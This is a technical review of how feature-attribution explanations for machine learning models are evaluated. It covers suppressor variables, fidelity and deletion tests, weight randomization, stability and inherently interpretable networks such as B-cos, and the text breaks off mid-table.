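Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a problem with two features. The first is the class, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise. The second, the suppressor, is only noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best classifier's second coefficient is −c·s₁/s₂ times its first. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this factor is −1.01, so the suppressor's coefficient is slightly larger in magnitude.

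In this problem, gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, permutation importance and counterfactuals all assign importance to the suppressor. The covariance pattern does not, and neither does a version of Shapley values based on how much of the variation in the class each feature accounts for.

Two kinds of plot show where the difference comes from. A partial dependence plot sets x₂ to a chosen value, draws x₁ independently and averages the model's output. When c is positive, this average falls as x₂ rises. An M-plot averages the output only over inputs that have the chosen value of x₂. Inputs with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, so the two effects cancel and the plot is flat. The methods that assign no importance to the suppressor all use the relationships between features in the data.

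Wilming and colleagues note that M-plots can mislead when features interact. They also don't expect real suppressors to always be completely unrelated to the class. If a suppressor carries a little information about the class, it is unclear how much credit it should get.

### PatternLocal

The covariance pattern applies to a linear model and gives one answer for a whole data set. PatternLocal, the method proposed in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapts it to single outputs of nonlinear models:

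1. Fit a linear surrogate around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Take real training examples, give more weight to those close to the input, and compute the surrogate's output for each.
3. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the feature from the surrogate's output. The slope of this line is the feature's score in the explanation.

Apart from a penalty that keeps the slopes stable, each slope is the weighted covariance between the feature and the surrogate's output, divided by the variance of that output.

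The paper illustrates the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so it classifies perfectly. If s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the input is (2, 1, 1) and the gradient is (2, 1, −1). The gradient gives weight to x₃, even though x₃ contains only the disturbance d. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix gives a result proportional to (2, 1, 0).

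This calculation uses covariances from the whole data set. Among examples close to the input, x₃ is less correlated with the other features, and PatternLocal uses that correlation to remove the credit. If s₁, s₂ and d all have variance 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the result is proportional to (2, 1.27, −0.36). As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches the gradient, which brings back some of the credit that PatternLocal is meant to remove.

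The main benchmark, XAI-TRIS, consists of images of simple block shapes hidden in noise. In half of the tasks the noise is smooth, so background pixels can act as suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But simple edge detectors, which ignore the model, did as well or better when the shapes moved and the noise was smooth.

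The second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions, and the network had to classify the lesions by shape. The paper measures how far an explanation's importance would have to move to match the lesions, and what share of the importance lies outside them. It reports both measures for all regions of the image and for only those with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Share outside, all regions | Distance, top regions | Share outside, top regions |
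|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.97 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.89 | 0.166 | 0.54 |

When all regions counted, PatternLocal hardly improved on LIME, and integrated gradients did better on both measures. Among the top regions, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but 83 percent of the importance it assigned was outside the lesions. Each method's settings were also tuned on images with known answers, which a user with a real model wouldn't have. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the input, and a given position must mean roughly the same thing in every image.

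### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake for an explanation to credit a suppressor. They argue that people who use explanations to debug models, make discoveries or choose interventions assume that a highlighted feature is related to the class. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the quantity to be predicted and x₂ is independent of y. The best model, x₁ + x₂, always outputs y, so its output is independent of x₂.

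The opposing argument, made earlier for the two-channel classifier, is that the coefficient describes the model correctly because changing only the recorded value of x₂ changes the output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise describes SHAP values based on such edits as "true to the model".

The two sides agree about the facts. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features associated with the class. A suppressor influences the model but is not associated with the class. The scores in their benchmark measure how well a method finds the class-associated features. LIME's score of 0.6 therefore shows that it is poor at finding these features, but not that it misdescribes the classifier.

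The same disagreement affects tests that delete features and measure the loss of accuracy. Deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse, so these tests give higher scores to explanations that assign it importance. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests, but it is the right result for someone who wants to know what the model relies on.

Requiring each important feature to be associated with the class on its own excludes features that are informative only in combination. In the PatternLocal example, x₁ alone carries no information about the class, because s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever s₁ is. The same is true of x₂. By this standard, none of the three features is important, although together they determine the class. Counting features that are informative in combination would include x₁ and x₂, but also the suppressor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also notes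 that interactions can create information that no single variable contains, and argues that measuring importance requires knowing how the variables affect one another.

### Watermarks and the limits of synthetic tests

An attribution map may be of little help even to someone who only wants to know about the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

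Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance they gave that area, while the version of the training data accounted for at most 3 percent. A user who saw a highlighted watermark therefore couldn't tell whether the network had learned to treat it as a sign of a dog.

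Some of the credit that the maps gave to the watermark may still have been correct, because the watermark did affect the outputs of networks that had never seen one in training. These networks scored 0.87 when half of the test photographs carried a watermark and 0.90 when none did. The experiment shows that the maps are bad at detecting this kind of shortcut, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the networks.

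The watermark study used real photographs, but most tests with known answers use much simpler data. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* notes that many of these tests avoid realistic correlations between an object and its background. The choice of task can also determine which method performs best. The edge detectors that did well on XAI-TRIS benefited from the sharp outlines of its shapes. In the brain scans, where the lesions have soft edges, practically none of the importance in the edge detectors' top regions fell on a lesion.

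Haufe and colleagues accept that synthetic benchmarks can only partially validate a method, because they can't cover every realistic situation, but consider them useful for finding failures. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that typical neural networks have more interactions, among more features, than the models they tested. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a method to do well on such networks if it does badly on their models.

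## Tests on trained models whose correct explanation is unknown

When researchers control neither the model nor the data, they have to test an explanation indirectly. They can measure how well a surrogate predicts the model's outputs, delete the features the explanation ranks highest, scramble the network's weights, or compute the explanation again. Each test can expose some bad explanations but will miss others.

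### Held-out fidelity

Held-out fidelity is how closely a surrogate g matches the model f on inputs that played no part in fitting the surrogate. One measure is the squared disagreement, the average of (g(x) − f(x))². Many papers report R² instead:

R² = 1 − (squared disagreement) / (variance of the model's outputs).

R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the model's average output, and negative for one that does worse. R² and squared disagreement can rank surrogates differently. Suppose the model's outputs have a variance of 0.1 around one input and 0.0004 around another. If the surrogates for these inputs have squared disagreements of 0.01 and 0.0004, their R² values are 0.9 and 0. The second surrogate is closer to the model, but it explains none of the variation in the model's output.

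Burger proposes Target-Model Skill, which has the same form as R² but replaces the variance with the squared disagreement of a reference predictor that the user chooses. In his experiment with 50 inputs near a network's decision boundary, the reference always predicted the network's average probability in the neighbourhood. The table gives the surrogates' results by distance from the input.

| Distance from the input | Share of samples | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
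|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall disagreement is the average of the disagreements in the three regions, weighted by each region's share of the samples. The closest region contributes 0.043 × 0.109 = 0.005 to the overall figure. If the disagreement there doubled, the overall figure would rise only from 0.054 to 0.058. At the explained inputs themselves, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogates were off by 0.19 on average.

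This problem gets worse with more features, because random samples rarely land close to the input. Burger's samples had a standard deviation of 1 in each of two features. With ten such features, only one or two samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the input, so the average would contain almost no information about that region. Anyone who reports fidelity for a local explanation should therefore also report the error at the input and close to it.

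Similar fidelity also doesn't imply similar coefficients. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult census data, which record whether someone earns more than $50,000. He fitted one surrogate to real records resembling each person, and another to the same records after shuffling each feature separately. The two surrogates disagreed on the most important feature in 20 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when he only drew a new sample of real records. But their squared disagreement with the forest on nearby held-out records was almost the same, at 0.0064 and 0.0066.

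In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) extend the fidelity test to methods such as SHAP that don't produce a surrogate. For each feature, they average the attributions of training examples with similar values to get a curve of attribution against feature value. To predict the model's output for a new input, they read the features' contributions off their curves and add them up. They tested this on 13 real data sets with four types of model.

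| Explanation | R² | R² with each curve's values shuffled | R² with each curve rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.82 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.76 |

Shuffling a curve's values keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The score then collapses, which shows that it depends on what the explanation contains. Rescaling multiplies each curve by the factor that fits the model best. This raises LIME's score most, because LIME's L2 penalty shrinks its coefficients. Much of LIME's low score therefore comes from effects that are too small rather than wrong.

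SHAP's lead also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent. On simulated data of this kind, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence. An explanation can't score higher on this test by describing interactions. The score also covers the attributions for a whole data set together, so a good score doesn't mean any particular explanation is right.

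### Samples that could not occur

Fidelity depends on which inputs the user samples, and some samplers produce inputs that couldn't exist. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of the Adult data and found that 73 percent of the resulting inputs broke physical constraints. Most of these had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Both are zero for most people, so noise makes each one negative half the time and at least one negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, whereas resampling real records produced no violations.

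LIME's own sampler broke these constraints in only 0.2 percent of samples, but that test used a different set of features, which left out capital gains and losses. A separate check for unusual records flagged 36 percent of LIME's samples, compared with 10 percent of real held-out records. Samples can therefore avoid impossible values and still combine possible values in unlikely ways. This happens mainly when features are strongly correlated. For the radius and perimeter of breast tumours, which have a correlation of 0.998, adding noise to each separately produced unusual pairs 66 percent of the time. Correlated noise reduced this to 12 percent.

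Realistic samples also have a drawback, because they can hide which feature a model uses. In the lender example, rent is always a third of income, so finding out which of the two the model uses requires an unrealistic applicant whose rent changes while their income doesn't. Burger therefore argues that the samples should match the purpose of the explanation. Realistic samples suit a description of how the model treats actual applicants, but a study of hypothetical changes may need unrealistic ones.

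### Fidelity to the model and accuracy on the data

Eshbaugh measures fidelity over a whole data set with a linearity score, the R² between a network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. As a check, he trained a network on the function x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network fit the data well (R² = 0.98), but its linearity score was −0.01. A score near zero is expected because the function is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

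In the earlier insurance example, the linearity score was 0.92, but the surrogate's R² on actual costs was 0.11 lower than that of a linear model trained directly on them. If every model is fitted and scored on the same data, this gap equals the part of the network's error that a linear model could predict. The network left 13 percent of the variation in costs unexplained, and the gap was 11 percent of that same variation, so most of the network's error followed a linear trend. A better-trained network would probably have shown a smaller gap.

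Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both middle incomes and the top tenth. For middle incomes, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. For the top tenth, the surrogate's was 0.84 and the network's was 0.93. The surrogate therefore matched the network about equally well in both groups, but it predicted prices much less accurately than the network for middle incomes and more accurately for the top tenth.

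Selbæk and Hammer found something similar for classification. The chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.92 for the original models, 0.90 for the predictors built from SHAP, 0.88 for a plain linear model and 0.85 for the predictors built from LIME.

### Deleting features

A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with a neutral value, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation's score. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a faster rise is better. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps for each test and averages the class probability over the sequence. It also measures faithfulness correlation by deleting random sets of features and correlating the sum of each set's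 attributions with the resulting fall in the output.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied both tests to 30 sales series. Deleting values in the explanation's order changed the forecast much faster than deleting them in random order (p < 0.001), and restoring them in that order recovered it faster (p < 0.01). This shows that the ranking contains information about the model, but random order is a weak baseline. Deletion and insertion scores also depend only on the ranking, so exaggerating one feature's importance a hundredfold doesn't change them if the order stays the same.

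The result depends on the replacement value, even for a linear model. For the lender's applicant (income 3, debt 1, score 4), gradient times input gives 9 for income and −4 for debt, so income ranks first by signed value. SHAP, which compares this applicant with the average one (income 5, debt 2), gives −6 for income and 4 for debt, so debt ranks first.

| Replacement value | Score after replacing income first | Score after replacing debt first | Score after replacing both |
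|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 8 | −1 |
| Average applicant | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Each method scores best when the test replaces missing features the same way the method does. Gradient times input scores best when the test replaces them with zero, and SHAP scores best when the test uses the average applicant's values.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved results of this kind for linear models in general. Replacing features with zero favours gradient times input and integrated gradients, whereas adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. They also compared more than 15 methods on the image network ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs. The deletion rankings changed substantially with the replacement value, so a researcher could choose a value that makes a favoured method look good.

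Another objection is that the edited inputs are unnatural. The output may fall because the deleted pixels mattered or because the network is reacting to the grey patch that replaced them. Picard and colleagues measured how far each edited image was from ordinary images in the network's internal representation. Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images. Replacement values that removed more information also made the images less natural.

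The shape of a deleted region can also reveal what was in it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore adds a test called ROAD, which fills in the deleted pixels in a way meant to limit this leak. Another problem is that an explanation can be optimized for the test itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for rankings with good insertion and deletion scores, so a high score on those same tests is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

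### Retraining after deletion

The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") addresses the objection about unnatural inputs by retraining. Researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest from every image in the data set, train a new network on the edited images and measure its accuracy. If the explanation is good, deleting these features should reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in the data, though every measurement requires training a network again.

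ROAR's inventors found that many popular methods did no better than random deletion. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) deleted 90 percent of the features in three image data sets and found that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random deletion. They argue that the test is at fault, because it deletes features with high positive attributions and leaves those with negative ones.

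Suppose floppy ears appear in 70 percent of dog photographs and 30 percent of cat photographs, so the network treats them as evidence for a dog. The test deletes the ears from dog photographs, where they get a positive attribution, but leaves them in cat photographs, where their attribution is negative. Floppy ears now appear only in cat photographs, so the new network can use them as a perfect sign of a cat. The deletion created this clue even though the explanation was right about the original network.

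Deleting features by the absolute size of their attributions avoids this problem but not the problem of duplicates. If the lender's records list the same debt twice and the model uses only one copy, a correct explanation ranks that copy highly. If that copy is deleted, a new model can use the other one.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, delete the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. Their fastest version retrains only the network's last layer on a tenth of the data, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original network unchanged. Integrated gradients did best on all three small data sets in this test, but it was almost indistinguishable from random on a larger transformer network.

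Cai and colleagues regard the results on the small data sets as support for their test, because they had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to do better. But they replaced deleted features with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, and Picard and colleagues show that a test can favour a method that shares its baseline. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that integrated gradients is more faithful. More generally, full retraining measures how much information about the class the features contain, and the original network may not use all of it.

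### Scrambling the network's weights

In a randomization test, researchers replace some or all of a network's learned weights with random ones, explain the same input again and compare the two explanations. If they are nearly the same, the explanation can't depend much on what the network learned in the randomized layers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists versions that randomize the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the top or the bottom.

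Some methods fail clearly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image network and found that SplitLRP's explanations barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The result is harder to interpret when the explanations are only somewhat similar. For example, gradient times input is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the weights are, so for a white digit on a black background, the trained and scrambled networks both produce a map in the shape of the digit.

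*GNN-VIEW* (2026) deals with this by also comparing scrambled networks with each other, which shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the network's design alone. For a weather model, the integrated gradients of the trained network and a scrambled one were less similar than those of two differently scrambled networks.

A test's result can depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after researchers scrambled a medical image network, its built-in explanation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original. But the top tenth of image patches by importance in the two explanations overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is misleading for maps whose values are all positive and similar in size. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

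The order of scrambling matters as well. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 after scrambling only the fourth layer of a network, but −0.18 after scrambling the first four. The high value could mean that the explanation does not depend on the fourth layer, or that scrambling this layer alone hardly changes the network's output. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how much the output changed.

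### Repeating the explanation

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, so running them twice on the same input gives somewhat different results. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran both methods several times on a random forest's predictions for 120 people in the Adult data. The typical rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that a small number of runs is usually enough to estimate this kind of stability.

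Patel used the difference between runs as a baseline for judging other changes. He rounded each person's age to the middle of a range before passing it to the forest, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges and two ways of setting their limits. The change in Kernel SHAP's value for age was larger than the usual difference between two runs in all six versions, while the change in LIME's value was larger in only two. Without this baseline, a researcher might have attributed all of LIME's changes to rounding.

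Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 6 percent of people, and the R² of LIME's surrogates stayed at about 0.54, so someone checking only these figures would have missed the changes in the explanations. But some of the changes in Kernel SHAP's values were justified, because the forest was receiving different ages.

In one test, LIME was less stable when its samples were more realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889. Two versions that fill hidden patches with realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723.

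More flexible surrogates can also be less stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a neural decision tree. An ordinary decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether income exceeds $20,000. The neural version makes each sharp threshold gradual, then adjusts all the thresholds together to fit the model being explained. The table compares the two surrogates on four of the eight data sets. Fidelity is R² on perturbed samples, and stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs.

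| Data | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, all except Ames housing, but lower stability on all eight. On the California data, the linear surrogates gave almost identical explanations every time but accounted for less than a third of the variation in the model's outputs, so stability can't be used as a measure of fidelity.

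Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the neural tree's lower stability is not a weakness, because more variation raises the chance that some run finds a more faithful explanation. This would help only users who run the method many times and can recognize the most faithful one. The model and the input are the same in every run, so differences between runs come from the explanation procedure. Someone who receives a single explanation can't tell which parts of it would change in another run.

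### Comparing methods

Users can also compare how different methods explain the same input. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting on a prediction. This is a sensible way to decide which predictions to investigate, but it can't establish whether an explanation is correct.

Methods can disagree because they measure different things. In the lender example, income had a gradient of 3 and a SHAP value of −6, and both were correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to interactions and correlation between features. Methods divide the effects of interactions differently. They also fill in missing values differently, so when features are correlated, methods can disagree even about a feature with a purely linear effect.

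Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their explanations are correct when the methods share a flaw. In the earlier example of a model that outputs x₁ or x₂ depending on a third feature, unweighted LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed exactly, but both gave half the credit to a feature that had no effect on its own at that input.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

The tests can contradict each other, as Shanklin and colleagues proved for two common deletion tests. *DocXEval* (2026) measured how often this happens for models that process documents. Five faithfulness measures, including faithfulness correlation, produced very similar rankings of explanations. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. The agreement among the five is limited evidence that their rankings are correct, because all five remove parts of the input and observe the output, so they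 share the problems of deletion tests.

Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, either by adding noise to their curves or by shuffling the curves' values. They then counted how often the original scored better than the damaged version on each measure.

| Measure | Original scored better than noisy version | Original scored better than shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94–99% | 99.8% |
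| Prediction from the explanation | 93–98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76–96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 36–37% | 29% |
| Complexity | 33–34% | 28% |

Infidelity makes small random changes to the input and compares the change in output that the attributions imply with the actual change. It usually scored noisy explanations worse than the originals, but it scored shuffled ones better about two thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its sensitivity to the sizes of attributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. Noise often makes one feature stand out by accident, so these measures usually scored the noisy version better than the original.

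Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It did well here because both kinds of damage make the curves jagged, but it would not detect a wrong explanation that varied smoothly. In ranking the four undamaged methods for the same model, max-sensitivity had almost no correlation with Selbæk and Hammer's own measure (0.04), and even faithfulness correlation reached only 0.45. Two tests can therefore both detect obvious damage well and still rank undamaged methods differently.

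### What a pass establishes

For each test, it is possible to construct an explanation that passes but is wrong or useless.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fidelity | The surrogate predicts the model's outputs on inputs like those sampled | A surrogate that uses rent when the model uses income |
| Deletion | Replacing the top-ranked features with the chosen value changes the output quickly | Attributions in the right order but of the wrong size |
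| Retraining after deletion | The deleted features contained information about the class that a new network couldn't recover from the rest | An outline of the object drawn without using the network |
| Randomization | The explanation depends on the scrambled weights | The gradient with every sign reversed |
| Repetition | Random sampling has little effect on the result | The same list of features for every input |
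| Agreement between methods | The result doesn't depend on which of these methods the user picks | Credit that all the methods give to an irrelevant feature |

Using several tests together rules out more errors than any one of them alone. For example, a gradient with its signs reversed passes the randomization test, but a few small changes to the input would show that the output rises when the gradient predicts it will fall.

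An explanation that passes every test has passed only on the inputs that the researchers tried. The theorems of Günther and colleagues show that firm conclusions about other inputs also require some limit on how complex the model can be.

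## Networks built to be read linearly

If a network's coefficients change too quickly from one input to the next, researchers can look for a better explanation or build a different network. Some train ordinary networks so that their gradients stay constant over a wider area, while others change the architecture so that the network computes its own coefficients.

### Training for wider linear regions

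Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, try to enlarge the linear regions around the training examples. They measure a region's size by the distance from the input to the region's nearest edge. This distance is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over the hidden units, where z is the unit's value before activation. Günther and colleagues found that a gradient is informative only if its rate of change has a known limit within some radius, and this distance provides such a radius.

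Maximizing the distance directly is difficult because it depends only on the closest unit and can grow without limit. Lee and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss for every unit:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|).

The first term is small if the unit's sum changes slowly with the input. The second term, weighted by C, is zero once the sum is at least 1 away from the switching point. In the two-unit network at (1, 0.8), the sum of h₂ is 0.2 and its edge is 0.14 away. Adding 0.8 to that unit's constant would bring the sum to 1 and move the edge to a distance of 0.71. This change would also alter the score, so training has to balance wider regions against accuracy.

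| Task | Training | Accuracy | Median distance to the nearest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 |
| Handwritten digits | With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 |
| Handwritten digits | With penalty, other settings | 97% | 0.0297 |
| Identifying speakers | Ordinary | 98% | 0.00006 |
| Identifying speakers | With penalty | 98% | 0.00021 |
| Identifying speakers | With penalty, other settings | 97% | 0.00125 |

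For digits, the median distance grew about 15-fold at the same accuracy and 50-fold with accuracy one point lower. But the regions were still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.03 amounts to changing one pixel by 3 percent of its range.

The method did much less for a larger network trained on photographs with about 270,000 input values each. Calculating the distance to the edge required too much computation for this network, so Lee and colleagues searched near each photograph for the largest change in the gradient. The method reduced the median of these changes by only 6 percent, with almost no change in accuracy.

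Wider regions don't always make better explanations. In a two-feature example, the penalty produced a central region where the gradient was zero, so the coefficients there didn't show which features determined the class.

### Networks that output their own coefficients

A year earlier, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had proposed networks of the form

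f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + …

Each h is a concept, which can be an input feature or something the network learns, such as a diagonal stroke in a digit. A second part of the network computes the coefficients θ from the input. This form alone does not guarantee that a coefficient matches the function's slope. For example, x² fits the form with θ(x) = x and h(x) = x, but at x = 3 the coefficient is 3 and the slope is 6, as in the earlier example of a frozen map.

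The training loss therefore penalizes the difference between the network's gradient and the gradient it would have if the coefficients were constant. When the concepts are the input features, the penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. For f(x) = x² with θ(x) = x, the gradient at x = 3 is 6 and the coefficient is 3, so the penalty is 3. A low penalty means the coefficients accurately predict the effects of very small changes to the input.

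A low penalty doesn't guarantee that the coefficients change slowly. For example, the function ‖x‖, the length of the input, has the form above with θ(x) = x/‖x‖. This is also its gradient, so the penalty is zero. But between (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) the first coefficient goes from 1 to −1.

Accuracy fell only slightly on easy tasks. On MNIST digits, it was 99.11 percent without the penalty and 98.7 percent with the strongest one. On the COMPAS data about defendants, a self-explaining network reached 82.0 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for logistic regression.

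To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one coefficient at a time to zero and compared the drop in predicted probability with the coefficient's original value. They consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels, because the network's form lets them remove a concept cleanly. But removing a concept this way lowers the score by exactly θᵢhᵢ whatever the network has learned, so the design produces much of the agreement. Changing the input would also change the other coefficients.

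They also searched for nearby inputs with very different explanations, and found self-explaining networks much more stable than LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. For learned concepts, however, their measure divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, not the change in the input, so a network can score well even if a small change in the input changes its concepts sharply. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) exploited this by constructing altered inputs that changed the explanation substantially but left the output the same, and traced the problem to the part of the network that computes the concepts.

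### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace each weighted sum w·x in a network with

(ŵ·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1).

Here ŵ is w rescaled to length one, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. The designer chooses B. The unit is linear when B is 1, and a larger B shrinks the output unless the input and the weights point in nearly the same or opposite directions.

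For a unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the input (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the weights, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A linear unit with coefficients (0.6, 0) gives the same output for this input. The input (5, 0) has the same length but points along the weights, so its output is 5, the maximum for that length.

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying these matrices together, as for a ReLU network, gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's score is W(x)x. The layers of B-cos networks add no constants, so no local bias is left to explain. A feature's contribution is its coefficient in W(x) times its value, and the contributions add up to the score.

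*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends this to networks with normalization and attention by including the normalization factors and attention weights in W(x). So W(x) is a frozen linear map, but the network is designed to make that map readable.

Training makes the network's linear coefficients readable. The loss is lower when the correct class scores higher, and a unit can produce its maximum output only if its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training therefore turns the weights towards patterns that are common in the class. Böhle and colleagues displayed the coefficients as pictures, which resembled the objects in the photographs.

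This pressure also discourages suppressors. In the earlier two-channel example, the coefficients (1, −1) cancel a disturbance. If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 2, the input is (3, 2), and its cosine with those coefficients is only 0.2. With B = 2, the unit's output would shrink to a fifth of its linear value.

On ImageNet photographs, the B-cos versions of 11 standard convolutional networks were between 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The gap was larger for some newer designs, at 5.0 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 10.3 for the smallest vision transformer, but only 0.7 for the largest transformer of the same type. The 2022 versions also took up to 60 percent longer to train and run.

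To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues combined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to each class fell on the photograph of that class. The table gives this share as a percentage for three networks.

| Network | Even spread | W(x)x | Integrated gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated gradients, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
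| ResNet-50 | 11 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| Vision transformer (base size) | 25 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |

The test assumes that a class's score comes only from its own photograph. If weak evidence for that class elsewhere in the grid also contributes to the score, a correct explanation loses points, as the paper acknowledges.

Some B-cos networks also learned to raise the scores of all classes using the edges of the image, then lower the scores of the wrong ones using the object. The contribution maps showed this correctly but were hard to interpret until Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets.

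### Does W(x) predict what happens when x changes?

W(x)x equals the score at x, but the coefficients in W(x) change with x. The table shows how much this matters for the single B-cos unit above by comparing its actual output with two linear models taken at (3, 4): the frozen map, with coefficients (0.6, 0), and the tangent model, with coefficients (0.984, −0.288).

| Input | Actual output | Frozen map | Tangent model |
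|---|---|---|---|
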